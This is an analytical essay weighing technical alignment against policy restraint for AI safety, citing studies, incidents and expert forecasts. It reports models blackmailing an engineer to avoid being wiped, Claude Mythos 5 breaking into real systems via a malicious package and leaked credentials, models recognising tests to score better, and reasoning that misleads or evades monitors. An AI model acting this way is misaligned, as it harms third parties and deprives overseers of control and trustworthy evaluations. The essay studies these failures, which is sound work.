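Kahneman called a forecast based on a reference class "the outside view" and a forecast based on the details of the case "the inside view". Both phrases have since become common in debates about AI, often with a looser meaning. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists things he has heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, correcting for a suspected bias by a guessed amount, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He had the impression that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

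He objects that the looser methods get undeserved credit from research on reference classes. Studies found that reference classes improved forecasts, but they didn't show that strange-sounding ideas are false. He recommends that people stop using both phrases and name the method they mean. He doesn't oppose any of the methods, and says he loves reference classes.

One reviewer replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another commenter still found the two phrases useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, as long as nobody assumed the first kind was better.

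A further reply was that people in the AI debate sometimes use reference classes too little. Some had argued that AI had just reached insect-level intelligence, at about the time computers matched the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had thought that AI was at insect level around 1990, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it had reached that level in the 1970s. Such impressions had clearly been unreliable, which was a good reason to distrust the new one even without defining "insect-level".

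Yudkowsky worried that people who took Kokotajlo's advice would say "reference class" instead and keep choosing classes that gave the answer they wanted. He suggested treating an argument as only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. By this test, most comparisons of superintelligence to aircraft, or of a halt to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are analogies. A halt might pass as a member of the class of all treaties, but only because those treaties differ so much that their average is a poor guide to any one of them. Analogies can still help us find out what made restraint or engineering succeed, but they don't justify a percentage estimate.

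### Using base rates fairly

Forecasters should choose their comparison classes before looking up the rates, because choosing afterwards is the easiest way to cheat. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the published protocol for the treaty review, did something similar by setting out planned comparisons by policy area, type of enforcement and study design. Two people who disagree about AI could do the same by each naming the classes they consider fair before either checks the figures.

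Analysts should use several comparison groups and report the result for each, because an average would hide the disagreement between them. For example, 68 per cent of the countries that explored nuclear weapons never acquired them, compared with 41 per cent of those that launched a programme. The average of about 54 per cent describes neither group.

The outcome has to match as well. A yearly risk of 1.14 per cent per country sounds small, but if ten countries could build superintelligence and each ran that risk independently for ten years, the chance that at least one would try is about 68 per cent. That would be a good record for a treaty meant to slow the spread of a weapon, but a poor one for a halt that a single breach could ruin. (Trying isn't succeeding, so the chance of an actual disaster would be lower.)

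A past success can count as a failure if the comparison includes a deadline. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a model treaty, 13 years later. Aviation's fortyfold improvement took about half a century. For someone who expects superintelligence within five years, both were too slow to count as successes.

The same strict standard of success should apply to both routes. The treaty review looked for effects on outcomes such as child labour, and gave no credit for signatures or good intentions. By that standard, a training method shouldn't count as a success just because it raises a model's score on a safety test. And if critics discount the Non-Proliferation Treaty because many of its members never wanted nuclear weapons, they should also ask how many well-behaved AI models had a dangerous tendency for the training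 to remove.

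## What AI developers and governments have achieved so far

Developers have spent years trying to align real AI systems, and companies and governments have begun to impose some limits on AI. The results of these efforts are more direct evidence about the two routes than any comparison with aircraft or nuclear weapons. The same three questions apply to every attempt: whether it changed how an AI system, a company or a state behaved, whether the change carried over to other situations, companies or countries, and how far the result is from what safety requires.

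### Training Claude not to blackmail people

In 2025 Anthropic reported that leading AI models, including its own, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model that handles an organisation's email learns that a man named Kyle is about to have the model wiped and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained this behaviour out of later models.

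Kutasov and colleagues first looked for the cause of the misbehavior. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model could also act, for example by sending an email. They concluded that where the safety training had gaps, the model relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about rebellious AI. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

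To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers generated about 10,000 examples, closely resembling the test cases, in which an AI resisted temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

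Training on examples in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice produced the same improvement, even though these examples looked much less like the test. It took 3 million tokens of training data instead of 85 million.

In separate audits that tested the models in many other situations, training on cases like the test didn't reduce misalignment, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not.

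In another experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AI cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. With a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

This is a real success by a fairly demanding standard, because behaviour improved in situations that the training hadn't copied. It is still far from what safety requires. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing, but a score of zero only puts a ceiling on the failure rate. If a model gets through n independent trials without a failure, the true rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about

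3 ÷ n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, which would allow up to 3,000 failures in a million real dilemmas. This bound applies only if the real dilemmas resemble the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

### How widely do such fixes work?

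Other evidence on whether alignment training carries over is mixed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the plans of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so Anthropic evidently hadn't found a method it could rely on everywhere.

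Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can already measure, and the agents would have no score to improve if a fault couldn't be measured.

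OpenAI's latest models show that progress can be uneven. According to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to tell the user about an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions, but such instructions help only where someone has thought to include them.

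### What the tests missed

Testing before release also failed to predict misbehaviour more serious than any Anthropic had previously reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each began as a hacking exercise in which the model had to find secret text on a target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

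Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found a disposable email service and used it to register with PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. It then published a malicious package there, which fifteen systems installed. The model used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the history were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted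 the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. An internal research model identified that it was on the real internet and stopped at once, but it usually kept attacking when researchers reran the same situation.

There are reasons not to exaggerate these incidents. Anthropic had told the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse. The models pursued only the exercise and didn't hide what they had done. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But a configuration error can't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access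 on purpose, and the model again took a series of unauthorised actions.

In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is quick progress for a few months, but 30 per cent would be far too high in real systems. The rate may not apply there, because the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

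### Why a better score need not mean a smaller problem

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an advantage in tests because it had trained on similar cases and because it often recognised that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests dropped unexpectedly to zero. Researchers identified a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

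A simple calculation shows how misleading this effect can be. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8 per cent. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real situations but recognises 90 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 1 per cent, even though the successor is no safer.

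AI models seem to be recognizing evaluations more often. In its safety report on its November models, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Those monitors depend on models writing down their reasoning, and newer models need to do this less. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the transcripts of its incidents, it missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's own account that the environment was simulated.

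The danger also depends on how much damage a model can do when it fails. A model that attempts clumsy blackmail in a fifth of tests may be less dangerous than one that misbehaves once in ten thousand tasks but can break into a bank. Expected harm will therefore rise, even as test scores improve, unless developers reduce the failure rate faster than the possible damage and the number of tasks together increase.

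### Telling an easy problem from a hard one

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) described three broad possibilities for how hard the technical problem might turn out to be:

- In the optimistic scenario, methods that already existed in 2023 are largely enough to align advanced AI, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
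- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

The company warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until someone builds very powerful AI. This limits what good behaviour can show. Suppose someone thinks the three scenarios equally likely. She also thinks that today's models had a 90 per cent chance of behaving well in the optimistic scenario and an 80 per cent chance in each of the others. If they do behave well, the probability of the optimistic scenario should rise from 33 per cent to only

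0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 36%

Observations are more useful if the scenarios disagree about them.

| What researchers might observe | Scenario it favours | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Old fixes keep working on stronger models and unfamiliar tasks | Optimistic | Some carry over, but Mythos 5 behaved worse than weaker models |
| New faults appear, and researchers find the causes and remove them | Intermediate | True of blackmail; only partly true of the faults behind the break-ins, for which Anthropic found no single cause |
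| Faults become harder to detect as models improve, and fixes mostly conceal them | Pessimistic | Models recognise more tests and write down less of their reasoning |

The record fits the intermediate scenario best. The strongest optimistic claim is that the methods of 2023 would be enough. That is hard to defend after the break-ins, which happened even though Anthropic had by then added a good deal to those methods. Nothing observed so far rules out the pessimistic scenario.

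*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) explains why good results with current models leave it uncertain how hard future ones will be to align. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the mathematical problem P versus NP. If developers only have to train away faults that people can easily detect, he considers alignment no harder than the steam engine and expects them to succeed. But he sees little evidence against alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

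Hubinger mainly argues that researchers have met only the easy versions of the hard problems. People can still review what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they won't be able to once the work is beyond their understanding. Most of the misaligned models that researchers had found when he wrote were easy to detect, for example because they stated their bad intentions in their reasoning. And developers had done little training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit, which reward a model for gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance that such training would prove catastrophic, higher than his estimates for the other two dangers he considered.

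Evidence has changed his mind about one of the three. He used to give a 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned just by learning to predict text. He lowered this to between 1 and 5 per cent after developers scaled up this kind of training enormously without that happening. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* gives a similar overall picture, in which parts of alignment have proved easier than people feared but the hardest part remains untouched.

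Hubinger wrote before the break-ins. The blackmail was easy to detect because its motive was stated in plain English, whereas the reasoning of Mythos 5 misled a monitor built to catch such behavior. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to conceal anything, so this case is closer to the hard version of the problem but still falls short of it.

Optimists can reply that an aligned model could supervise its slightly stronger successor, which could supervise the next, so that people never have to oversee a model far more capable than they are. This might well work, but only if the early models are as well aligned as they look, because a misaligned model that helps to train its successor could pass on its misalignment.

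### Restraint for the sake of safety

On the social route, motives matter as well as results. If a company gives something up to reduce AI risk, that shows concern about the risk can change what companies do. A limit imposed for another reason may also reduce the risk, but it lasts only as long as that reason does.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is the clearest case of restraint for safety. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay that also called for new laws (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the company moved the start from November to January, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

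Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. This is probably because the delay applies to one stage of the work at one company. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever researchers learn in December.

The estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If the next model is better aligned and harder to steal, the six weeks were worth more than a few days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, which may matter more than the delay.

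Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference may roughly show how much further a company will go if its rivals have to do the same. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. This proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish every act of restraint.

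The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 shows how little the willing governments have agreed on. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and will alert one another to serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

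Shared alerts could still be useful. Several companies' models have broken into outside systems during tests, and a developer that hears quickly about such a case can check its own tests for the same error. But the Paris Call doesn't oblige anyone to hold back a model.

The Paris Call may not be a step forward from earlier declarations. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google and Meta, promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep within those limits. Each company could choose its own limits, but the Seoul promise was still stronger on paper than the Paris one, and it covered two of the most important companies missing from the Paris Call.

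### Restraint for other reasons

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued a directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The directive is important evidence that a government can be willing to interfere with a leading AI product. The government acted without waiting for Congress to pass any of the bills that would let it block dangerous models.

But a restriction by nationality only controls who can use a model, and a company can still train a stronger one. It is more like an export control than a safety rule. A government might impose it because it considers the model dangerous in anyone's hands, or because it sees the model as a national advantage that foreigners shouldn't share. In the second case, it might also want its companies to develop AI faster. The directive is therefore good evidence that states can restrict AI, but weak evidence that they are willing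 to slow it down.

Opposition to data centres has had more visible effects. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, found that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025, including about $18 billion blocked outright. State politicians have also taken up the cause. In early 2026, for example, New York legislators proposed a three-year moratorium on permits for new data centres.

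Most of these campaigners worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the look of their neighbourhood. Some politicians connect the issue to AI itself. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, he said it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. Even so, a developer can satisfy most local complaints by paying for its own power station or building in another state, and neither makes AI safer. A shortage of data centres would slow medical research and chatbots as well as the training of dangerous models, and a company short of computing power can save it for training.

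Such limits could still help advocates of a halt, because they show that ordinary voters can stop projects that very rich companies want. This resembles the history of nuclear power more than any diplomatic precedent. Protesters at Bodega Bay changed what the industry could build without having a theory of reactor safety. Local opposition has the same weakness in both cases, since a project that one community turns away may go elsewhere.

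### The two records compared

The table applies the questions from the beginning of this section to the main attempts. A technical change carries over if it holds in situations the developers didn't train for, and a social one if it reaches other companies and countries.

| Attempt | Did behaviour change? | Did the change carry over? | What safety would still require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Claude to give ethical advice | Yes, on tests | Yes, to separate audits | Evidence that it works on much stronger models |
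| Newer Claude models after Mythos 5 | Partly: harmful acts in about 30% of simulated cases instead of 80% | Unknown outside simulations | A rate close to zero, and monitors that a model can't mislead |
| Anthropic's delay | Yes | It binds only Anthropic | A much longer delay that covers every serious competitor |
| Paris Call | Too early to say | Not to the US, China, Google or Meta | Common limits, with verification |
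| US directive of June 2026 | Yes, for access to two models | It leaves training alone | Limits on developing dangerous models |
| Opposition to data centres | Yes, for many projects | Developers can build elsewhere | A limit on the total computing power for training |

The technical record is stronger in one respect, because researchers have improved the properties they care about, measured the improvement and sometimes found it in situations they hadn't trained for. On the social route, the restraints clearly meant for safety are small and voluntary, and the stronger measures have other aims. Nobody has shown that any of them substantially reduces the risk from superintelligence.

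Part of this difference arises because technical results are easier to measure. Kutasov and colleagues could train the same model in a dozen ways and compare the results, but nobody can test how 2026 would have gone without the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI also employ large teams to train and test their models, while serious work on an international limit has had far less support, so the technical route's better record doesn't by itself show that it is more tractable.

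The technical and social records both come from easy conditions. Developers have aligned models that people can still switch off, and Anthropic has accepted a delay that left it near the front of the race. Harder tests would be aligning a model that could take over and getting a company to let a rival win. A clean score on a blackmail test is weak evidence that the first would succeed, as is a signed declaration for the second.

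### Why neither trend can be extended

The blackmail test measures only a fault that researchers had already found, so Claude's improvement on it from 2025 to 2026 doesn't show that developers will have solved alignment in another year or two. The break-ins, for example, came from a kind of situation that Anthropic had never tested, a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

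A real trend can also fail to hold for a stronger model. Anthropic found that biased reasoning of the kind behind the Mythos 5 incident has generally declined from one released model to the next. Mythos 5 was an outlier, so a forecast based on earlier models would have been wrong about the model that did the most harm. The decline has resumed with the newest models. Anthropic has some evidence that additional alignment training explains this, but it hasn't identified a definite cause of the original fault, so it can't be sure that the next model won't be another outlier.

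Progress on the social route is even less linear. For most of 2026, a forecaster could have pointed to Amodei's words in January as evidence that no leading company would slow down voluntarily, but by the end of November his company had voluntarily slowed down. The June directive took effect far faster than any treaty or act of Congress could. An accident could also change policy quickly, as Fukushima did in Germany, so a record of weak agreements is poor evidence that strong ones will never come.

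Political change can suddenly undo progress on AI policy. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A halt to AI development would have to survive every election and change of leadership for as long as it was needed. Alignment researchers rarely lose progress in this way, because a training method that worked on one model remains known even if it fails on the next.

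## What expert surveys and forecasts show

Trends in AI do not always continue, so people comparing the two routes often ask experts instead. Expert elicitation means collecting judgments or probabilities from specialists through a structured procedure, such as a questionnaire with fixed definitions. Several recent studies have done this for technical safety research or AI policy, but they asked different people different questions, few of which were about tractability.

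### What $10 million would buy

The most direct evidence on the technical route comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They divided technical work on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew well. Only 53 did so. For each area, respondents gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

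- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

The second statement is close to what tractability should mean, because it asks what a given amount of extra effort would achieve. These are some of the average ratings:

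| Research area | Importance | Tractability | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (training a model to imitate a person helped by weaker models, then repeating) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |
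| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

Respondents were more confident that money would improve the measurement of dangers than that it would produce ways to remove them. Six of the ten most promising areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Eliciting latent knowledge and iterated distillation both scored about a point lower on tractability. These two areas are meant for AI systems whose work people can't judge unaided, which is the part of alignment that Hubinger and others worry about most.

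O'Brien and colleagues report that eight areas were important but not tractable at this scale (their table of the largest gaps lists nine). Only two of the nine had an average tractability score below 3, which meant "neutral", so "not tractable" is too strong. Most of the nine were in computer security or in understanding how models work, and the researchers think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. For example, an expert could doubt that $10 million would secure a model's weights against theft but still think that $1 billion would.

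The areas also received very few ratings. Only four people rated access control, so one rating two points higher would have raised its average from 2.75 to 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas from the ranking because too few people had rated them.

In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. But the survey recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and people rarely spend years on a subject if they think more money for it would be wasted. The survey also excluded governance by design, so it can't show whether $10 million would achieve more there.

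A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked about alignment as a whole. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of the respondents read a description of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and compared it with other problems in AI. Of these, about 36 per cent called it harder and another 21 per cent much harder. Most considered it very important, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

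AI Impacts ran that survey in autumn 2023 and repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the 2024 results as still to come. The 2023 answers are hard to apply today because the "other problems in AI" have changed so much. A researcher who called alignment harder than getting a model to prove theorems was probably right, but theorem proving then turned out to be far easier than almost anyone expected. Difficulty also differs from tractability, since extra work on a hard problem can still be productive if few people have worked on it.

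### Desirable but unlikely policies

Researchers studying the social route have mostly asked what will happen. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements among experts rather than settle them. In mid-2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part. Of these, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both. Respondents rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, such as the EU setting up citizen panels on AI.

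The experts tended to see the policies they wanted most, such as greater citizen participation, as less likely. They also broadly agreed that whether European rules remain useful will depend more on enforcement than on their technical details.

This gap between desirability and likelihood does not show that the social route is intractable. Social measures vary widely, and a citizen panel has little in common with a halt. The same gap would almost certainly appear on the technical side too. If asked about a reliable way to align superintelligence by 2030, most alignment researchers would call it extremely desirable but rather unlikely.

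Moritz Räuker and Michael Aird used a more helpful question in their 2023 *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. They asked 107 people who knew the field how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. The answers rightly concern extra effort, but they combine how much the money would achieve with how much the goal matters. Someone who thinks a treaty is very unlikely to succeed might still support funding it because success would be so valuable.

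The most pessimistic results come from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which asked 350 foreign policy experts in 2026 about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented. The experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, and over 70 per cent named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change.

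These experts know far more than most AI researchers about why states sign agreements, so their pessimism deserves weight. Still, "keeping up" is a demanding standard, and nobody asked them whether alignment research would keep up either. An accident could also be the most likely trigger and still be unlikely to happen, or unlikely to be enough if it did. The experts were split on how many actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, which matters a great deal for a halt. About 46 per cent expected only a few, while 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other groups. A treaty between two powers could work in the first case but would be hopeless in the second.

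### Has anyone asked one panel about both routes?

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) comes fairly close to comparing the two routes directly. It reports how 76 experts rated 27 measures on the same scale. These included technical measures, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and institutional ones, such as protecting whistleblowers or having an outside body set risk limits, with companies ready to stop development at once if a model exceeded them.

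The experts judged whether each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. Between 51 and 84 per cent agreed that filtering would be effective, depending on the risk. The range was 51 to 78 per cent for the limits that could stop development. Agreement was highest for reporting safety incidents, at 70 to 91 per cent.

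This puts a fairly strong social measure level with a technical one when respondents assume, as Uuk and colleagues told them to, that the law requires every measure, that companies carry it out well and that a competent regulator supervises it. Those assumptions were a sensible way to find out which measures are worth having, but they removed most of the disagreement over whether the social route is tractable, which is about whether governments will pass such laws and enforce them.

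The feasibility ratings have the same problem. At least 91 per cent of respondents treated each measure as feasible, but "not feasible" meant only that the science or technology wasn't mature enough. An expert who was certain that no government would ever order a company to stop had no reason to choose that answer. The ratings could therefore reflect immature science, the usual obstacle to technical measures, but not the lack of political will that can block social ones.

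In a February 2026 poll, 58 people due to attend a conference on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) chose up to three social or technical fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy were the most popular, and only 15 per cent chose technical safety research. But people can prioritise work they think is very hard. One respondent called slowing AI down "a heavy lift" but wanted much more work on it because they thought the alternatives were too fragile.

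No published study seems to have asked one panel what the same extra effort would achieve on each route by the same date. O'Brien's results are estimates of the return on $10 million, while those of Ojanen and the Council on Foreign Relations are estimates, by different people, of how likely a policy is.

### Even odds of a restriction

Forecasts have an advantage over ratings because they can be checked against what happens. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly collects forecasts from several hundred experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy. It also includes about 60 "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

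In May and June 2026, the panel forecast when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought that models had already become dangerous enough, while others, who expected it later, argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action, or that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release.

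The US directive on Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed. It didn't count toward the forecast because the models had already been released. That rule was reasonable, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on its wording. The directive showed in June that a government would interfere with a leading AI product, yet the official forecast remained open.

Even a correct forecast of this event would give little information about a halt, because a company can train a stronger model while a release is blocked.

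The same survey helps to judge hopes that an accident will change what governments want. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% by 2031

If the foreign policy experts are right about the most likely trigger, it will probably come too late on the timelines of people who expect superintelligence within five years.

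### What one surprise can prove

LEAP's most striking forecast was about mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Opinions varied widely: Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that a quarter of experts put the chance above 81 per cent and another quarter below 30 per cent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 230 people gave 38 per cent to a similar question, isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

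AI did this in 2026. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the November computer check of the Riemann hypothesis.

A forecast of 60 per cent isn't wrong when the event happens, so this result doesn't show that experts badly underestimate technical progress. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 60 per cent chance happen about 60 per cent of the time, and nobody can check that with one event. The timing was more of a surprise, since the median expert had given only a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 20 per cent by 2030.

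Even these forecasts are awkward to grade. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. LEAP's question requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2 per cent by 2027 because he had noticed this rule, but 40 per cent by 2030 and 80 per cent by 2040.

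| Deadline | Median expert | Score if the 2026 solutions count at once | Score under LEAP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.64 if the institute has recognised a solution by then, 0.04 if not |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 if it has, 0.36 if not |

The same forecast for 2027 is therefore either very wrong or almost exactly right. The result for 2030 is also uncertain, because the institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution.

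A long series of forecasts would be much better evidence. If a panel gives 20 unrelated events a 20 per cent chance each, about four should happen. If ten or more did, the panel would almost certainly be underestimating such events, because a calibrated panel would see this less than 0.3 per cent of the time. But forecasts about AI are related. One unexpected advance can make a dozen of them wrong together, so 20 questions about AI and mathematics may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

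The other results so far are mixed. LEAP's median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 per cent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33 per cent on one version of the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

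In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. However, Epoch AI checked another group's forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research.

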